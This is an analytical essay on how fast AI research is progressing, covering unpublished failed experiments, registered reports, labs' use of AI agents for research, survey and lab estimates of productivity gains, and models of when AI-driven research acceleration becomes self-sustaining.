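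Keeping test questions private doesn't stop a developer from submitting twenty versions of a model and announcing only the best score. Chatbot Arena was independent of the developers and received new questions from its users every day, yet companies could choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version and limit how many a company can test at once. Epoch AI also helps by running some tests itself, especially when it tests the version that customers use.

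Papers about training methods need different checks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends that researchers who propose a new optimizer report how much they tuned it and whether they tuned the baseline as much. Gencoglu and colleagues suggest that reviewers accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone runs the experiments. Journals would then publish the result whether or not the method worked.

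Reporting bias is therefore unlikely to explain most of the measured progress at the frontier, but it makes published gains a poor guide to whether research is getting harder. Suppose the typical new optimizer once gave a real speed-up of 1.5 times and now gives 1.1 times. Research would have become much harder, but readers wouldn't see this if researchers kept comparing their methods with a poorly tuned AdamW and reporting a speed-up of 2 times.

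## Whether unpublished failures slow research

When a team tests an idea, finds that it doesn't work and tells nobody, the next team to think of it has to run the test again. Suppose ten labs are interested in the same 100 ideas, of which only 10 work. The first lab to find a working idea publishes it, and the others adopt it without testing it themselves. Nobody reports failures, so all ten labs test each of the other 90 ideas. Together they run 910 tests, 900 of them on ideas that don't work. If they reported failures too, they would need only 100 tests. At one test per lab per week, the work would take 10 weeks instead of 91.

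Real labs would save much less, because they don't all try the same ideas. If each lab has time for only ten ideas and picks them at random, the ten labs run about 90 failed tests. These cover about 59 different ideas, so about a third of the failed tests are repeats. Labs that avoid their rivals' ideas will repeat fewer. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) cites several economic models in which stronger competition can lead firms to try more varied approaches and duplicate less work.

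Labs also check a rival's success before relying on it. If all ten labs test each of the 10 working ideas, reporting failures cuts the total from 1,000 tests to 190, a fivefold reduction instead of a ninefold one.

Repeating some failed tests is worthwhile. Suppose ten of 100 ideas work, but a test misses a working idea 30% of the time because of a bug or a badly chosen setting. Labs that share every result and never repeat a failed test will run 100 tests and miss three of the working ideas. If a second lab re-tests all 93 apparent failures, the labs will run 193 tests in total but recover about two of the three.

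Repeating a study can be useful even when it only confirms the earlier result. Earlier studies had found no benefit from hierarchical graph networks, which analyse a network of linked items by simplifying it in stages, but they used small datasets. A paper in PMLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop on disappointing results, repeated the comparison on larger and more varied data and also found no benefit.

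### Why rivals keep quiet about dead ends

Companies can gain from a competitor's wasted effort. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms racing to finish a risky project that may turn out to be a dead end. Either firm can switch to a safe project with a smaller prize. Each firm can see its rival's successes, but not the rival's failures or current project.

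A firm that discovers that the risky project is a dead end switches to the safe project without telling its rival, which keeps working on the risky one. In the model, firms prefer to hide dead ends whenever the prize for the safe project is greater than zero.

Hidden failures can make researchers drop good ideas as well as persist with bad ones. A firm that hears nothing from its rival may suspect a dead end and abandon a project that would have worked, with the less productive firm giving up first.

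This theory does not measure the amount of research that firms waste. Akcigit and Liu contrast Andrew Wiles, who worked alone and in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem for eight years, with the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians shared ideas and false starts on a blog and solved a problem in 37 days. The two problems were very different, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much time openness saves.

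Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments from firms and reward those that reveal dead ends. This scheme would be hard to run in AI. In their model, a failure proves that an idea is a dead end, but an AI company could claim a reward for a careless test or for an idea that nobody else would have tried.

### The case for publishing failures

The position paper *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers waste a lot of computing power on ideas that others have already tried. It gives no figure for the waste, but argues that in a field where researchers published more than 4,000 papers a month in 2023, people working on the same problems are bound to have the same ideas. Separate teams developed two well-known image-recognition networks, GoogLeNet and VGG, in parallel. Both teams published because their networks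 succeeded, but if both had failed, there would have been no published record of either attempt.

Karl and colleagues also think rewarding only success discourages risky research. A student who needs a publication may choose a small, safe improvement over an unusual idea that will probably fail. This could slow progress more than repeated tests do, because the field may miss a discovery instead of only losing some time and computing power.

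One of the best examples of a useful failure that Karl and colleagues give is a 1994 paper by Bengio and colleagues on vanishing gradients, a problem in training recurrent neural networks, which process sequences one step at a time. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM, a design that addressed the problem. But recurrent networks were already an established method, and Karl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers publish failures of established methods more often than failures of new ones. Failures of new methods are therefore harder to find out about, and other teams are more likely to repeat them.

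Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that language models have weakened the case for leaving failures unpublished. Finding a relevant failure among thousands of reports used to take longer than trying the idea again, but a language model can search the reports in seconds.

Lee adds that failures may be useful training data, citing a study by Toniato and colleagues in which failed chemical reactions helped a language model predict the results of other reactions. A model trained mostly on published successes may also be too optimistic about new experiments. Lee suggests testing this by asking models to predict the results of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but hasn't run the test and calls the overall case an argument, not a demonstrated fact.

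Better searching and journals that welcome failures help only if researchers write up their failed experiments. Lee cites work by Franco and colleagues, who found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results (those showing no effect) from a set of experiments funded by the American government.

### Promising to publish before the results are known

A registered report gives researchers a stronger reason to write up a failure. They submit their question and methods before running the study. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan and report any changes.

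Lee describes a study by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the comparison is good evidence that ordinary journals were missing many failures. It doesn't show that psychologists made discoveries faster once they could read about those failures.

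Bell and Kampman (2021) say in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that registered reports have an extra attraction in AI, because reviewers can catch a design flaw before anyone pays for the computing. But much AI research is exploratory, and researchers often can't predict which settings will be worth trying. Bell and Kampman suggest that the registered plan could describe how the researchers will search for good settings instead of listing them.

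AI researchers have made little use of preregistration so far. NeurIPS hosted a trial workshop in 2020 at which reviewers judged papers without seeing results, and a second workshop followed in 2021. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), no known journal in natural language processing (NLP) offered registered reports. The journal ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems allows researchers to register a study in advance, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023). Karl and colleagues think uptake has been slow partly because the field moves fast and researchers want to change their plans quickly.

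### What workshops and conferences have achieved

Some attempts to publish failures have faded. Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had little recent activity, and that nobody followed up a special issue from around 2011 on unexpected results.

Workshops have lasted longer but remain small. The 2025 proceedings of *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* contain 14 papers, some of which mainly report improvements. The April 2026 meeting, organised by Blaas, DCosta and colleagues, lists about 36 teams. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is due to meet for the seventh time in late October 2026. Its organisers plan discussions between researchers who report a failure and those who reported the original success.

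In April 2026, the main NeurIPS conference also announced a category for negative results (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS instructs reviewers to look for a surprising result, supported by deeper analysis, that changes how researchers approach an important question. A plain report that an experiment didn't work isn't enough. This is sensible for a conference whose readers have limited time, but it leaves out ordinary failures, which other teams are probably most likely to repeat.

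NeurIPS also made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official part of its 2026 conference. Researchers in the challenge re-test published claims. The challenge accepted 16 papers, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. The conference's main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

Ordinary failures may fit better inside other papers. Karl and colleagues suggest that researchers briefly list what they tried without success, even when their final method works. They see competition winners as good candidates for this, because organisers often publish the winning solution anyway. Such lists would take little work, and Lee's argument about easy searching also applies to them.

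### Reasons to expect a small effect

A lab that keeps good records can stop its own teams from testing the same idea twice, so the number of competing labs limits how often a failure is repeated. If the original example had three labs instead of ten, they would run 280 tests in total instead of 910. Labs also learn about some of their rivals' unpublished failures when they hire researchers from them.

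Many repeated tests are probably cheap, because labs can try an idea on a small model first. Suppose 80 of the 90 failures show up in a $10,000 test, and the other ten show up only in a further $1 million test. Those ten account for 93% of the cost of testing all 90 once. The total loss therefore depends mostly on how often labs repeat a few expensive failures. A careful lab might repeat some of these even after reading about them, in case the first lab made a mistake.

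These arguments are plausible, but labs don't publish the records that would confirm them. Even if the waste were large, ending it would give the field only a one-time boost. If a quarter of research effort goes into repeated failures, eliminating them would raise useful effort by a third. Labs add that much in about three months if total effort triples every year.

Published failures can also mislead researchers. For example, Limozin and colleagues found software bugs that had made the standard way of training reasoning models look worse than it was. A team that believed the published comparisons could have dropped the better method.

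Scale and tuning can cause similar mistakes. The re-tests of the Muon optimizer differ on how much of its advantage remains in larger models, not on whether it works. But a lab that read only Wen and colleagues' results might not have tried it.

Lee warns that a flood of careless failure reports could be worse than publishing none. Karl and colleagues reply that published successes have the same problem, since a lucky choice of settings can produce a false gain. But a lab that believes a false success will probably discover the error when it tries the method, while a lab that believes a false failure may never try it. Reports of failures therefore need to give the model size, the settings tried and the code, so that readers can judge whether a larger or better-tuned test is worth running.

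### When companies hide successes too

A university researcher usually publishes the methods that work and leaves the failures unpublished. A frontier lab may keep both secret. Hiding successes can do more harm than hiding failures, because other labs miss out on useful methods as well as running unnecessary tests.

Suppose each of ten labs has time to test only 30 of the 100 ideas, chosen at random. Each will find about three of the ten working ideas, but if the labs share their successes, they will all have nearly all ten. Even if they keep their successes secret, the gap may not last, since employees change jobs and rivals copy released models. Some secrecy may even encourage research, because a company has more reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can't use immediately.

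Publishing failures can also reveal successes. If rivals know which 100 ideas a lab has tested and the lab publishes the 90 that failed, they can work out which ten succeeded. A company that wants to protect its best methods therefore has a reason to hide its failures. New conference categories and registered reports are likely to change what universities publish much more than what frontier labs publish.

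### How to measure the loss

No study appears to have measured how much time or computing power AI researchers lose by repeating unpublished failures. Lee cites a 2009 estimate from The Lancet, a medical journal, that 85% of research investment goes to avoidable waste. But that estimate covers many kinds of waste besides unpublished failures, and it is weak evidence about AI labs.

Several labs could give an independent auditor their records of past experiments, with the date, model size, cost and result of each. The auditor would look for cases where one lab tested an idea after another had already seen it fail, and would set aside repeats that used a much larger model or better settings, because those might have been worthwhile. Dividing the cost of the remaining repeats by the cost of all the experiments would give the rough fraction of spending that the labs could have saved by sharing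 failures. The auditor could publish only that fraction, so no lab would have to reveal its ideas publicly. The hardest part would be recognising the same idea in two labs' records, especially if they had described it differently.

An experiment could test whether sharing failures speeds up research. In a contest like the one to make NanoGPT train faster, organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the teams a searchable record of earlier failed attempts. All the teams would have the same computing budget, so the organisers could compare how much each group improved training speed. The record should include a few ideas that failed at first but worked after better tuning, so that the organisers could see how often reading about a failure put a team off a good idea.

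## Whether AI systems are easing the shortage of researchers

AI systems have made some research skills much less scarce. At the leading labs they write most of the code, start and monitor experiments, and fix broken software. People still choose the problems, judge the results and decide which projects get computing power. A lab can therefore have far more research labour than it had a year ago and still be short of the researchers it most wants.

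### Tasks AI does and tasks people keep

Epoch AI has listed the tasks that make up AI research, partly so that labs can describe where AI does and doesn't help. According to Globaia, a website that presents data on AI trends, the list has 62 tasks, and Epoch gives its best guess at a rating for each, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). By these ratings, no task is at level 5, but AI already leads in writing code, generating training data, launching training runs and reviewing code. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power are all at level 1, where AI helps people think through decisions that they still make themselves.

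OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same list to sort the text produced by its researchers' coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In January 2026 the largest category was code. By August the agents were producing more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. Counting text understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and a program takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

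Agents have replaced some human help. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team ended its office hours.

AI tends to do best where checking its own work takes little time or computing power. An agent trying to make a program run faster can time each version in minutes, but one with an idea for a new network design may have to train a large model to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up the first kind of work more. They report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

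AI's judgement is also improving. Anthropic compared research decisions by its Claude models with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, Anthropic was testing its own product. Making a good decision within a project may also be easier than finding a project worth a year's work.

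Completing a whole research project is a harder test for AI systems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, draws on four attempts at autonomous research and finds weaknesses in both research taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often AI fails, but they suggest that it has trouble carrying out research as well as choosing good ideas.

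### What the labs' figures measure

Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Neither figure means that research is going eight times as fast. People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps only until another step becomes the slowest.

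Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate from the code figures how much more Anthropic's researchers get done. A commenter on his post notes that if coding takes half of an engineer's time, and the other half can't be shortened or skipped, even instant coding can only double the engineer's output. An eightfold rise in code means either that the other work has also become faster or that engineers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

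Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The company divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each on Epoch's scale every month. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. None of the work was fully automated. Globaia gives the monthly shares led by Claude from March to August 2026 as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%.

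Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, then compared them with ratings by staff. The two matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude's ratings seem no less reliable than a person's.

The 26% figure is weighted by the staff time spent on each task. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much, because they could spend all their time on the remaining 74% (1 / 0.74). The true gain may be smaller, because people still have to write the requests and approve the results, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead.

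In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's evidence comes from its own measurements. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked.

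An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Agents work quickly, but they pursue bad ideas and repeat mistakes. In OpenAI's analysis, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

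OpenAI's spending shows more clearly how much its researchers value the agents. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is over $150,000 across 250 working days, compared with the roughly $350,000 a year that Epoch estimates a junior researcher earns there. The heaviest tenth of users each used over $7,000 a day, or over $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but it is now using AI labour on a scale similar to its research payroll.

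OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The "intern" doesn't set its own research questions, which is the part of the job that most depends on experienced researchers.

### How much faster researchers work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked how much AI increased the speed and, separately, the value of their work. The two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may hardly matter to the project.

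The median gain in speed was 3 times. METR also asked three questions about value, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR doubts that the true gains are this large. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two of the questions. In the two cases where it could see the work, it was confident that the people had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about its earlier research on the subject.

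That earlier research was an experiment with 16 software developers in early 2025. On average, AI slowed them down, and they overestimated the time it saved them by 40 percentage points. Someone who says AI doubles their output is claiming that it cuts the time needed by 50%. If they overestimate by the same 40 points, the true saving is 10%, and their output rises by a factor of only about 1.1. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the error may be smaller now, but nobody has repeated the comparison with the latest models.

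Anthropic's staff reported larger gains, putting the gain from Claude at about 4 times in a poll of 130 people on the company's messaging system. METR (2026) later criticised a different survey, which Anthropic had used in a February report on the risks of its models, for having too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR also said that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

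### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

Another approach is to measure how quickly researchers' models improve, rather than rely on what researchers say about their own productivity. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of model improvement. Two months later, METR reached a different conclusion after examining internal data, interviewing staff and seeing the scores of unreleased models.

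According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had been gaining about 15 points a year and are now gaining about 29. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers rather than working alone.

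METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, so the improvement must come from better methods and data, whose contribution may have more than doubled. For example, if growing compute accounted for half of the original 15 points a year and still adds 7.5, the contribution from methods and data has risen from 7.5 points a year to 21.5, almost three times as much.

Gains this large are hard to explain with the usual estimates of how much researchers matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If researchers account for 34% of research effort, the upper limit implied by Anthropic's spending, AI would have to multiply their work almost fivefold for that speed-up (4.8^0.34 ≈ 1.7). That multiple is higher than Anthropic's staff claimed in the poll. Either researchers' labour matters more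 than its share of spending suggests, or AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment, or METR's estimate is too high.

The last explanation is quite possible. When METR included other companies' models in the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. One unusually large training run could also have produced a single jump, and if it did, other analysts put the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5 times. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the same problem across the industry, where evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

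A doubling would be faster than most forecasters expected. In August 2026 even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project put the chance of a pace this high below 4%. A year earlier, METR had asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with excellent forecasting records about a threefold acceleration, meaning a two-year period before 2029 with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the other group's was 8%.

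### When progress would keep accelerating by itself

A one-time gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress only for a while. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement in AI must raise research output enough to make the next improvement larger.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that labs could measure:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency growth > 1

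They set the first term, the return to research, at 1.

The last term measures how much a model gains from better methods. It is set at 6.5, so a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. This value comes from the relationship between training compute and capability, on the assumption that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. That assumption may be wrong if some methods work much better in large models than in small ones.

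The middle term is the percentage by which research effort rises when a lab's AI improves by one point. Nobody has measured it directly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

When a lab raises its efficiency by 1%, its model's score rises by 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 0.065 points raise it by about 1%. With a return of 1, that is just enough to support another 1% rise in efficiency. If each point raises research effort by more than 15%, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

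Epoch AI reports a recent pace of 14 points a year, or about one point every 26 days. At the threshold, improvements in AI would therefore have to raise research output by 15% every 26 days, or about sevenfold over a year.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues spread over those 16 points. This works out to a gain of about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is 1.09. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same period to reach the threshold.

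They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also equates researchers' productivity with total research effort, although much of that effort consists of experiments that still need the same chips. The table shows how other readings of the evidence change the result.

| Reading of the evidence | Rise in research output | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate at face value | 4× | 9% |
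| The same estimate, if AI already gave a gain of 1.3× in early 2025 | 3.1× | 7% |
| METR's survey, where the gain rose from 1.3× to 2× | 1.5× | 3% |
| Anthropic staff's estimate, if researchers are 34% of research effort | 1.6× | 3% |

A figure of about 3% seems more realistic than 9% for the period as a whole.

But productivity may have risen faster in recent points than the average over all 16 suggests. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The share of work that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which also suggests that recent models have helped much more than earlier ones.

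METR's estimate for Anthropic does not settle the question. If AI had tripled the pace of progress over those 16 points, and extra effort caused no crowding, research effort would have risen by about 7% per point. But with a parallelization penalty (λ) of 0.5, tripling the pace takes nine times the effort, which is a rise of 15% per point, right at the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. A generous estimate from the evidence would then exceed it. If the return is only 0.6, the threshold is 26%.

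Spending gives another way to estimate the missing term. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by the value of a more capable model compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 imply that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. At the upper end of that range, a lab would reach the 15% threshold only if it spent about half of its research budget on running AI. At the lower end, even spending the whole budget would fall just short.

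By the same calculation, a response of 9% would mean that running AI took up about 30% to 60% of research spending. Labs almost certainly spent far less than that in 2025, which is another reason to think 9% is too high. But running AI is now one of the fastest-growing parts of OpenAI's research computing. The comparison between better models and more copies also comes from two separate studies of older models, so it may be badly out of date.

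### When AI can take the place of researchers

A thousand first-year students probably couldn't do the work of one outstanding AI researcher, but the usual equation for new ideas adds up all research labour as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli avoids this assumption with a model that divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do however many copies a lab runs.

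AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, or in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and the amount they can do limits total research output. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

The model gives a ceiling for each case. With L human researchers, AI labour worth X researchers, and a share α of tasks that AI can do, research output can't exceed either of these:

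L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L + X

Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. The first limit is higher than one might expect because people can stop doing the automated tasks and concentrate on the others.

The table applies his model to a lab with a fixed human staff. The last column uses OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday and treats each agent-workday as equal to a human one, which is probably too generous.

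| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with unlimited AI labour | Output with AI labour worth 3.1 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2× | 1.9× |
| 50% | 5.9× | 3.2× |
| 90% | About 370× | 4.1× |

Running far more copies of an AI barely speeds up research when it can do only a quarter of the tasks, because people can't do the remaining work any faster. The number of copies matters much more once AI can do 90% of the tasks. At that point, the shortage of researchers has become mostly a shortage of chips to run AI on, or of methods that get more work from each chip.

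For a self-sustaining acceleration, both capability and efficiency must improve quickly enough to outrun rising research difficulty. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and both must be above 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody publishes a full list of research tasks with the date AI learned to do each. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work previously beyond it. After removing the progress due to more training compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

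Both central estimates are above 1 but very uncertain. When he varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%. He warns that the 49% isn't a forecast, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy data from past AI development.

Anthropic's figures suggest that his estimate of the capability return may be too high. In his model, the work that only people can do shrinks by about 92% a year at the recent rate. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude didn't lead fell from 99% in March 2026 to 74% in August, a rate that would halve it in a year. Putting that rate into his formula gives a capability return of about 1 instead of 3.45. Five months at one company is a very short record, but METR's tests consist of well-defined tasks, unlike much of a researcher's work.

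Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can show when AI can replace human labour but not whether the lab has enough chips to test the new ideas. It treats AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient labour. And it assumes that some tasks always need people, so it can't describe a lab with fully automated research.

### What becomes scarce next

The first new shortage is of people who can check and direct AI systems' work. Anthropic's engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and OpenAI's researchers still have to intervene in most longer tasks. Hiring more programmers would help little if the hard part is judging whether a result is true and deciding what to try next. An experienced researcher who can direct twenty agents well becomes more valuable as the agents improve.

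This shortage may not last long. AI already leads in code review by Epoch's ratings, though Anthropic still relies on people for much of it. Assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development, the AI Futures Project's six forecasters all expect an AI system in 2027 that can do all of a company's coding and match its best people's research taste. Such a system would also ease the shortage of good judgement, but the forecasters call their analysis highly preliminary.

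Computing power is likely to become the main constraint after that. Agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so a lab that uses more AI labour has fewer chips left to test the agents' ideas. OpenAI says computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI fully designs its own successors and only computing power limits the pace.

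OpenAI's researchers already seem to have more uses for chips than they have chips available, as a recent disruption suggests. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used to train Astra-class models by reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers increased their use of computing power on other models by about 85% of that drop. Some of those other experiments were probably less valuable, since the researchers hadn't already run them. But if the lab had too few ideas, it would have left more of the chips idle.

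METR did not see algorithms, computing power or data as a clear bottleneck at Anthropic over the following 12 months, though it changed its mind several times during the investigation. Computing power could therefore be the scarcest input without stopping progress soon. Anthropic could test this by giving some teams more agents and others more chips for experiments, then comparing how much each group improved its models.
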